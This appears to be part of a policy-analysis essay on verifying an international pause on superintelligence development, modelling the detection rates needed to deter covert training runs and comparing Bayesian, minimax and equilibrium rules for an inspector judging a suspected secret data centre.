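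Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. So both advance and get a payoff of 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 each would get from a mutual pause.

### How much detection is enough

Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers a secret advance can restart its own programme. If it does so in time, the cheater gets R instead of T. Write q for the probability that the discovery comes in time. A country whose rival is complying should also comply if:

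C ≥ q × R + (1 − q) × T

Both sides have already paid for the monitoring, so its cost drops out of the comparison. Rearranging gives the detection probability that removes the incentive to cheat:

q ≥ 1 − (C − R) / (T − R)

With Gan's payoffs, the detection rate that removes the incentive to cheat is 1 − 1.5/2.2, or about 32%. Tsebelis's formula for the patrol rate gives the same figure when the temptation (T − C) is 0.7 and the loss (C − R) is 1.5.

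The discovery has to come within the response window, which Gan sets at 12 months at the start of the pause. He assumes that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. The probability that none arrives in w months is e^(−mw), so:

q = 1 − e^(−mw)

A 32% chance of detection within 12 months requires a rate of 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, it would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme, but a country with these payoffs would still gain nothing by starting one.

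This detection rate is much lower than most people would expect a treaty on superintelligence to require. A country that cheated anyway would get away with it 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the monitors would need a rate of about 0.19 a month, six times as high.

They could not afford it. In Gan's example, monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and a country will sign only if this is no more than its gain from cooperating instead of racing:

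27 × m ≤ C − R = 1.5

Each country will therefore accept at most 0.056 findings a month, which gives a 49% chance of detection within the year. The rate needed for deterrence lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, well above the 1.0 it would get from a race. The 10% standard would lower the payoff by 5.2.

The threat to restart must also be credible. After a finding, the country that kept the agreement gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it would restart even if it had not promised to. Gan assumes that no finding is a false alarm.

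### Where the prior went

These conditions don't include either country's opinion of the other's honesty. A country with these payoffs will cheat if the detection probability is below 32%, and above that it will comply as long as it expects its rival to. Two officials who accept the same payoffs could therefore sign the same agreement even if one puts the chance of Chinese cheating at 2% and the other at 40%.

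Suppose a government thinks a successful breakout is worth 6 to its rival instead of 3.2, and the other payoffs stay the same. The required detection probability rises to 1 − 1.5/5, or 70%. Reaching it takes 0.10 findings a month and costs 2.7. Neither side will accept a cost above 1.5, so the agreement is no longer supportable. It fails from the start if T, the value of a successful breakout, is above about 3.9.

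It is reasonable to consider a change in T alone. Gan's formula makes sole control of the technology worth exactly twice as much as half of it, but a government might value sole control more than that because it would never again have to fear its rival. If sole control is worth 7.5 and a half share is still worth 2, T is 6. Raising the value of sole control from 4 to 4.9 is enough to rule the agreement out.

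By contrast, the agreement can survive if the value of control and the value of a half share rise in proportion. Doubling the value of control to 8, with a half share worth 4, raises T to 6.4, C to 4.3 and R to 2.2. The required detection probability is then 50%, and meeting it is still worthwhile for both countries because they also have more to gain from cooperating. An analyst therefore has to know how much a rival prefers dominance to an equal share, as well as how badly it wants the technology.

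An analyst who is unsure of T can assign probabilities to its possible values, as adversarial risk analysis does with an opponent's gains. Suppose each government thinks there is an 80% chance that a breakout is worth 3.2 to the other and a 20% chance that it is worth 6. Monitoring with a 36% chance of detection deters only the first type, so the violation probability is 20%. The agreement is still worth signing. A country of the first type expects 2.15 from complying and 2.13 from cheating. Subtracting 1.00 for monitoring from the value of complying leaves 1.15, a little more than the country would get from a race.

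Like Weissenberger's prior over types, the 20% is about what the other government wants. Signing the agreement reveals little about that, because a country of the second type has more reason to sign than an honest one. It would end up with about 2.6 by signing and cheating.

### The window gets shorter

The 12-month window is the time the follower in Gan's model needs to overtake a leader that has stopped. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but this help fades as it catches up.

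Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more of it and catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. The required detection probability stays at 32%, but the monitors have less time to achieve it.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Cost of monitoring | Payoff after monitoring |
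|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Both countries would rather race once the payoff in the last column falls below 1.0, which happens when the window is shorter than 6.89 months. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9, but Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months.

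The date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The date falls to month 10.9 if either a country needs two months to restart its programme after a finding or computing power doubles every three months instead of six. Gan also considers a treaty that commits both countries to the same verified safety research. This makes cooperation safer and moves the date to month 25.5.

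An agreement between near equals is harder. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. At half that cost, an agreement could at least begin.

The agreement also requires more trust in the rival as the pause goes on. In the example with two types of rival, the agreement is worth signing at the start if the chance that the rival is undeterrable is below about 28%. That limit falls to about 13% after a year and 2% after 18 months. Officials who disagree about the rival could ignore their disagreement at the start of the pause, but they would have to settle it before renewing.

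### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used an AI system to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text, and then checked the output himself. The 32% and the 6.89 months are easy to verify by hand. The shrinking windows come from the simulation, whose main targets are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and he calls the other national values illustrative. The results also depend heavily on the chances of catastrophe. In the scenario on which he bases the simulation, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month pause 2.3%, compared with 40% and 10% in the game. With these figures, the leader would rather wait than restart, because a race would probably destroy everything it hoped to save. The threat to restart is therefore not credible,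 and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat credible, but by month 10.4 monitoring is too expensive. With a much lower estimate of the danger, under which a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

So the month 18.9 result depends on an intermediate level of danger. It is best read as an example of how the parts of the model interact, and Gan describes such dates as conditional on the inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last.

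He also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still completes the most advanced system first, in month 39.6, even if it waits the full 36 months. If only finishing first matters, the follower's breakout achieves nothing. The model fits a world where a temporary lead is itself useful, for example for a cyberattack that cripples the other side.

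Gan acknowledges that false findings could make an agreement harder to sustain. His monitoring cost includes only resources, but political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections open enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. If they are right, governments may refuse monitoring that they could easily pay for.

An agreement that passes both tests may still fail. If each country expects the other to advance, each does better by advancing too, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both have signed and paid. The formula gives the detection probability at which mutual compliance can last, but neither government can learn from it whether the other expects compliance, so a prior about the rival's behaviour is still relevant.

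### Is cheating tempting at all?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make that prior central and argue that it need not be very favourable. They reject the assumption that T is larger than C. They argue that a race to superintelligence could provoke a war, end in loss of control or give a few people enough power to overthrow democracy, so even a state that expected to win should prefer mutual restraint. It would race only if it thought its rival was racing. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

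In their example, read in the way that fits their text, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is better when:

10 × p > 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p), or p > 1/9

A state should therefore comply even if it thinks its rival is 85% likely to be cheating. Verification only has to keep trust above a very low level. In Gan's formula, the required detection probability is zero whenever C is at least T, so the two papers share the same logic but have different payoffs.

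Katzke and Futerman defend their payoffs against people who want the United States to race because superintelligence would bring military dominance. They reply that losing control of anything that powerful would be disastrous. This is a good answer to someone who ignores the danger, but a government may accept the danger and still think that coming second is more dangerous. In their own example, a state goes ahead when it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that its rival will build one otherwise.

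Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips with built-in devices that can prove what the chips have computed, allow for a temptation to cheat. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Once one side detects cheating, both race. Cheating does not pay if:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first cheater wins < 1

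If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the first cheater's chance of winning is below 74%. Quick detection would keep that chance near 50%, because the cheater would have little time to build a lead. As in Gan's model, the calculation uses no prior probability of cheating, and the result depends largely on the speed of detection.

The value assigned to winning is again the weakest assumption. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, and above about 2.2 cheating is the better choice even if detection leaves the cheater with no advantage. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that mostly wants to keep what it has would put the value near 1, while a state that values each extra piece of territory as much as the last would put it between 2 and 10. At a 10% risk, most of that second range is too high for any agreement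 to work.

In Aarne and Petrie's model, more danger makes the agreement more stable. With a prize of 1.5, cheating is never worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe exceeds one third, however large the cheater's head start. The formula printed in their report would put this point at two thirds, but one third follows from the condition above. In Gan's model, more danger can have the opposite effect, because it may stop the injured country from restarting. Aarne and Petrie exclude this possibility by treating defeat as no better than catastrophe, so the injured country has nothing to lose by racing. They concede that real states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. A cheater that knew its rival had this preference could expect it to give way.

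## One suspected secret training run, judged by each method

In this hypothetical case, a pause like the one in Gan's model is in force, and a monitoring system flags a building in the other country. The building isn't on the list of declared data centres, draws about 130 megawatts day and night, and has large cooling towers next to it. The inspector can challenge the other country or wait.

This hypothetical case uses the payoffs and error rates of the arms inspection example so that the methods can be compared fairly. The results below are original calculations from those invented numbers, not published findings. The inspector loses 1 if she challenges a complying state, 3 if she challenges a violation and 12 if she leaves a violation unchallenged. Challenging a violation therefore reduces her loss by 9, so, as before, she should challenge when the probability of a violation is above 10%.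 The state gains 1 from an unchallenged violation, loses 3 from a challenged one and loses 0.5 from a false accusation. In any one period, the system has an 80% chance of raising an alarm if the state is violating and a 5% chance if it is complying.

### What could raise the flag, and what else looks the same

Mechanisms for finding a secret project fall into a few families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* catalogues 28 verification mechanisms and puts those for covert projects in their own group. One obvious sign to look for is electricity use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI computing power, draw about 130 megawatts. But large, steady loads are not rare. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone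 exchanges and round-the-clock factories also use about as much power at night as by day. The United States alone has 137 known crypto-mining sites, the largest of up to 500 megawatts.

Cooling equipment can be more revealing. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. This clue disappears at smaller sizes, because the equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

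Cooling towers suggest that a building is full of computers, but they don't show what the computers are doing. A data centre that only answers customers' queries has the same towers, and a pause on training might well allow such a centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in a workload declared to be answering queries, at least when the chips train in step with each other. The inspector would probably need access to the site to install such a meter, so it is more useful once the site is already under suspicion.

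Construction work is harder to interpret. *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that techniques for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other underground structures. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suspects that a Chinese military complex may hide a project to build artificial general intelligence. But he thinks the complex probably is a hardened command centre, which would also explain much of the digging. He found no public evidence of large-scale computing there, and adds that China would hide such evidence if it had a secret project. That possibility is a fair reason to give the missing evidence little weight, but it doesn't make the project more likely, a point that analysts who studied Iraq overlooked.

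Missing chips are also ambiguous because some of them were smuggled into China. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought chips equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power. A Chinese company with smuggled chips has a reason to hide them whether or not it means to break a pause, so an undeclared building full of chips is weaker evidence of a secret training run than it looks.

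*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that satellite and infrared images could identify suspect sites for inspectors to visit. It also says that developers could defeat this by spreading the training over many small clusters. But a very scattered project would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it. Staff behavior can also mislead inspectors, because a researcher who suddenly stops publishing may have joined either a secret project or a military one that the treaty permits.

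An inspector who combines these signs must also account for the number of sites she screens. The 5% false alarm probability applies to the whole country, so if she screens 200 sites and their false alarms are independent, the probability at each site can be only about 1 in 3,900. With 5% at each site, a completely honest country would produce an average of ten false alarms per period.

### What anyone has published about the probability

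There seems to be no published probability that a state is secretly training a frontier model in breach of an international limit, which is unsurprising because no such limit exists. The published judgements are mostly about how well a state could hide a project if it had one, and they conflict.

Katzke and Futerman write that keeping the development of superintelligence secret is "likely impossible given the scale required", but they don't quantify this. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident. They conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden facility with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and the flagged building is at the top of that range.

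Plan A comes closest to giving a figure. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog quotes its authors as saying that a covert project would have to both stay undetected and progress fast enough, and that the chance of this is less than 10% in their scenario. This judgement combines two probabilities. If a hidden project were certain to progress fast enough, the figure would imply a chance of detection above 90%. If the chance of fast enough progress were only 20%, the figure would be compatible with a chance of detection just above 50%.

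The paper concludes that a covert project would not be worth starting. The reader replies that China might sign and cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States down even if the secret project failed. But that is more a reason to sign than to cheat, since China would get the same benefit if it complied.

In the branch of Plan A's scenario with a covert project, the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. That is only 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029, but it would fill five buildings like the flagged one.

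Some detection probabilities don't depend on anyone's judgement. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart one in every 1,000 chips that carry built-in monitoring devices. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 tampered chips at that stage. But that figure covers only one way of cheating at one point in the supply chain. Nobody appears to have measured the detection and false alarm rates of a system that watches a whole country, so the 80% and 5% in the hypothetical case are as open to challenge as any prior.

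### How much the prior matters

With these error rates, an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by 16, and silence multiplies them by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. The table gives the results for four inspectors with different priors.

| Prior | After an alarm | Without an alarm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% | wait in both cases |
| 1% | 13.9% | 0.2% | challenge only after an alarm |
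| 30% | 87% | 8.3% | challenge only after an alarm |
| 50% | 94% | 17% | challenge in both cases |

The inspectors who start from 1% and 30% have very different opinions of the other state, but both should challenge it over the flagged building, and neither should have challenged it the day before. Given the other two inspectors' priors, the flag should not change their decisions, so they did not need to spend money on the monitoring system.

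Dividing the threshold odds of 1 to 9 by each likelihood ratio gives the range of priors in which the decision depends on the alarm. An alarm barely justifies a challenge at prior odds of 1 to 144, a probability of 0.69%. Silence barely justifies waiting at prior odds of 19 to 36, or 34.5%. Every inspector whose prior is between these values should challenge after an alarm and wait without one.

Inspectors could disagree considerably and still have priors within this range. The history of nuclear safeguards suggested that the probability of a violation at any one time was roughly 1%, which falls inside the range, though nothing shows that this figure applies to AI. A prior of 90%, used to illustrate the case of Iraq, falls well outside it. An inspector with that prior would still see a 65% chance of a violation if the system raised no alarm.

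The quality of the test determines how wide the range is. The odds at the upper end are 76 times the odds at the lower end because the likelihood ratio for an alarm is 76 times the ratio for silence. The harm from each of the two mistakes only moves the range up or down. If a right challenge saved 90 instead of 9, the range would run from 0.07% to 5%. Officials who disagree about how dangerous a secret model would be may therefore reach different decisions even if they agree on the chance that one exists.

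### When the inspectors cannot agree on one prior

Robust Bayesian analysis lets an inspector start with a set of priors instead of one. The set might contain each committee member's opinion, or every probability that an analyst can't rule out. The inspector updates each prior separately, and if one action is best under all of them, she takes it.

Suppose a committee's priors run from 1% to 20%. After the alarm, its members put the probability of a violation between 13.9% and 80%. They still disagree widely, but every estimate is above the 10% threshold, so they can challenge the other state without resolving their disagreement.

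If the most trusting member has a prior of 0.1%, the committee's probabilities after the alarm range from 1.6% to 80%. That range now includes the threshold, so the analysis doesn't settle whether to challenge. A committee with priors from 1% to 50% agrees to challenge after an alarm but can't agree on what to do without one.

Evidence does not bring the members together either. In the committee whose priors range from 0.1% to 20%, the most suspicious member's odds are 250 times the most trusting member's both before and after the alarm, because the alarm multiplies everyone's odds by 16. But a second alarm of the same strength would raise the most trusting member's probability from 1.6% to 20%, putting the whole committee past the threshold. The second alarm would have to be independent of the first. Another satellite picture of the same cooling towers would not be, but a report from someone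 who works in the building might be. Waiting for a second alarm uses up part of the response window.

If there is no time, the committee needs an extra rule, and which rule to use is debatable. It could minimise the largest expected loss over the priors in the set. With these payoffs, a higher probability of violation raises the expected loss of every policy, so this rule always follows the most suspicious member. The trusting member may reasonably object that her prior has no effect on the decision.

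Comparing the expected loss from each mistake seems fairer. Challenging over this alarm has an expected loss 0.84 higher than waiting if the trusting member is right, and 7 lower if the most suspicious member is right. A member who wants to wait would therefore have to explain why the low prior deserves over eight times as much weight as the high one, though this doesn't prove that the committee should challenge.

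An inspector also can't avoid the problem by admitting every prior from 0% to 100%. Someone certain of innocence or guilt stays certain after any number of alarms, so the set still runs from 0% to 100% after the alarm, and the inspector has learned nothing from it. To use the evidence, she has to exclude the extreme priors and justify the cutoffs she chooses.

### Rules that don't ask for a prior

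With these payoffs, the minimax loss rule is to challenge in every period, whatever the monitoring system reports. The inspector then loses at most 3.

Minimax regret makes some use of the evidence. The inspector's regret is 1 if she challenges a compliant state and 9 if she leaves a violation unchallenged. Suppose she challenges after every alarm and also in a share s of the periods without one. Her expected regret is then:

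if the state complies: 0.05 + 0.95 × s

if the state violates: 9 × 0.2 × (1 − s)

The larger of her two expected regrets is smallest when they are equal, at s = 1.75/2.75, or about 64%. Both are then 0.65.

An inspector who followed this rule would challenge an honest state in about 65% of periods. She would behave as if the prior were 34.5%, the upper end of the range in which the evidence determines whether to challenge, because only at that prior would a Bayesian be indifferent about challenging when the system is silent. Like the least favourable priors in the coastguard and accounting examples, this prior comes from the structure of the problem, not from knowledge of the other state. A government that adopted minimax regret would therefore act as if it saw a one-in-three chance of Chinese cheating in every period, without publicly stating that figure and having to defend it.

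The rule's result also depends on when she applies it. If she waits for the system's report before comparing a regret of 1 with a regret of 9, she challenges 90% of the time, whether or not there was an alarm. The system's error rates have no effect, because under this rule she can't use the signal to judge which state of the world is more likely. To benefit from the monitoring, she has to choose her response to each possible report before any report comes in.

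### The equilibrium figure

Equilibrium analysis gives a prior of 0.69%, the lower end of the range of priors for which the inspector's decision depends on the evidence. The two figures have to match for the same reason as in the coastguard example. If the other state violated less often, the inspector would ignore every alarm, and if it violated more often, she would act on every one. Either way, the state would want to change its behaviour.

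The equilibrium probability of a violation, however, doesn't help the inspector decide whether to challenge this particular building. It rises to exactly 10% after the alarm, and at 10% challenging and waiting have the same expected loss. In equilibrium, she challenges after 31.5% of alarms, but nothing about the building determines whether its alarm should be one of them, so she can only choose at random with that probability. The equilibrium describes how the two sides behave over many alarms, or what an outsider should expect of them.

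The inspector does better if she has announced a rule and is bound by it. If she challenges after every alarm, she deters the state by a comfortable margin and her average loss is 0.05 per period. The table compares her average loss per period under this rule and the others. The last column assumes that the state can be deterred and knows the rule.

| Rule | After an alarm | Without an alarm | Loss if the state complies | Loss if it violates | What the state does |
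|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, prior 0.1% | wait | wait | 0 | 12 | violates |
| Bayesian, prior 1% or 30% | challenge | wait | 0.05 | 4.8 | complies |
| Minimax loss | challenge | challenge | 1 | 3 | complies |
| Minimax regret | challenge | challenge 64% of the time | 0.65 | 3.65 | complies |
| Equilibrium, unannounced | challenge 31.5% of the time | wait | 0.02 | 9.73 | is indifferent |
| Announced rule | challenge | wait | 0.05 | 4.8 | complies |

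The two minimax rules also deter the state, but they give the inspector 13 to 20 times the losses from false accusations that the announced rule does. The trusting Bayesian does worst, because a state that knows she will ignore every alarm has no reason to comply.

The Bayesians who start from 1% and 30% both do what the announced rule requires, but they may disagree about what kind of challenge the alarm justifies. So far a wrong challenge has meant a loss of 1, which might be about right for a demand to visit the building. Suppose the challenge is instead to end the pause, which means a loss of 10 if the other state was complying and still saves 9 if it wasn't. The threshold then rises from 10% to 53%, so the inspector at 87% would end the pause and her colleague at 13.9% would not. An inspector who trusts the announced rule to deter everyone would think the alarm was almost certainly false,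 and would visit the building only because she had promised to. It is therefore much easier to agree on sending inspectors than on what to do if the other state refuses to let them in.

### Adding states that nothing deters

The equilibrium calculation assumes that the other state weighs gains and losses as the inspector expects. Some states may not, because their leaders might want the technology whatever the consequences, or one of their laboratories might be training a model without telling them. Let u be the probability that the inspector faces such a violator, whom no rule deters. Weissenberger's test-ban model included this type, and combining it with the equilibrium changes the result.

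The inspector is indifferent between challenging and not challenging after an alarm when the total probability of a violation is 0.69%, whichever kind of violator is responsible. If u is below 0.69%, violations by deterrable states make up the difference. If u is above 0.69%, the inspector challenges after every alarm, because a challenge is justified even when every deterrable state complies, and this leads the deterrable states to comply. The total is therefore the larger of u and 0.69%.

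| u | Chance that a deterrable state violates | Total violation probability | Probability of a violation after an alarm | Alarms the inspector acts on | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69% | 0.69% | 10% | 31.5% | 0.08 |
| 0.3% | 0.39% | 0.69% | 10% | 31.5% | 0.08 |
| 2% | 0% | 2% | 25% | all | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 80% | all | 1.00 |

When u is 0.69% or less, undeterrable violators do the inspector no extra harm, because deterrable states violate correspondingly less. Above 0.69%, undeterrable violators do extra harm but also make her threat to challenge credible. In the announced case, the inspector knew the alarms were false and needed a treaty obligation or a reputation to make her act on them. With u at 2%, one alarm in four is true, so she would challenge anyway. Deterrable states can work this out without an announcement.

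The inspector again needs a subjective prior, because nobody can calculate u from payoffs. But she doesn't need to know u precisely. If she is sure it lies between 0.69% and 34.5%, she should challenge after an alarm and wait if there is none. If u is below 0.69%, challenging after this alarm is no worse for her than waiting, provided the other state is playing the equilibrium.

The deterrable states comply only if they realise how suspicious she is, but that proviso matters less than it might seem. If they think she trusts them, some will violate, and the total probability of a violation rises above u, which strengthens the case for acting on an alarm. Overlooking this could still lead her to wait wrongly when the system is silent. If u is 10% and there is a 30% chance that a deterrable state has misjudged her, the total is 37% and she ought to challenge even without an alarm.

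### If the other state hides the building better

All of this relies on a test that catches 80% of violations, and the other state can try to lower that rate. It could spread the training over several smaller sites, or put the chips underground with their own power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government could power the flagged building without the public grid. Progress in chips would also help it hide the training, since the same report puts the yearly improvement in performance per watt at a factor of 1.6. If that continued for the five years of Plan A's pause, the computing power that now needs 130 megawatts would need about 12, close to the size at which Clymer's program began to miss data centres.

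Suppose these efforts cut the detection probability from 80% to 20%, while the false alarm probability stays at 5% and the inspector knows both figures.

| | Detection 80% | Detection 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 16 | 4 |
| Likelihood ratio of silence | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Priors for which the evidence decides | 0.69% to 34.5% | 2.7% to 11.7% |
| Equilibrium violation probability | 0.69% | 11.7% |
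| Inspector's expected loss in equilibrium | 0.08 | 1.23 |

The inspectors who start from 1% and 30% now disagree about whether to challenge, with or without an alarm. The first waits even after an alarm, which raises the chance of a violation to only 3.9%. The second challenges even without an alarm, when the chance is still 27%. The committee with priors from 1% to 20%, which was unanimous before, now has no verdict in either case. If the detection probability fell to 5%, the same as the false alarm probability, an alarm would carry no information and would not change the decision for any prior.

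The equilibrium changes even more. Acting on every alarm no longer deters the state, because a violation now brings it an average gain of 0.2. To restore deterrence, the inspector must also challenge in about 8% of the periods without an alarm. She is willing to do that only if violations are common enough to justify a challenge even without an alarm, so the equilibrium probability of violation jumps to the upper end of the range. Including violators who can't be deterred, the total probability is the larger of u and 11.7%.

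Minimax regret now also implies a prior of 11.7%, because it and the equilibrium both make the inspector indifferent when the system is silent. But under minimax regret she challenges in 88% of those periods, compared with 8% in equilibrium. The equilibrium rate is just high enough to make the state indifferent, while the minimax regret rate balances the inspector's own possible regrets without regard to the state's incentives.

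Announcing a rule lets the inspector avoid most of the loss that concealment adds. If she commits to challenging after every alarm and to random visits in slightly more than 8% of the other periods, the deterrable state complies, and her expected loss falls from 1.23 to about 0.13. Her true loss may be even lower, because random visits are less accusatory than visits prompted by an alarm.

The worst case is concealment that the inspector doesn't know about. If her prior is 30% and she still assumes an 80% detection rate, she will treat the lack of an alarm as evidence against a secret run and lower her estimate to 8.3%. She will then wait, when the correct estimate is 27% and she should request a visit.
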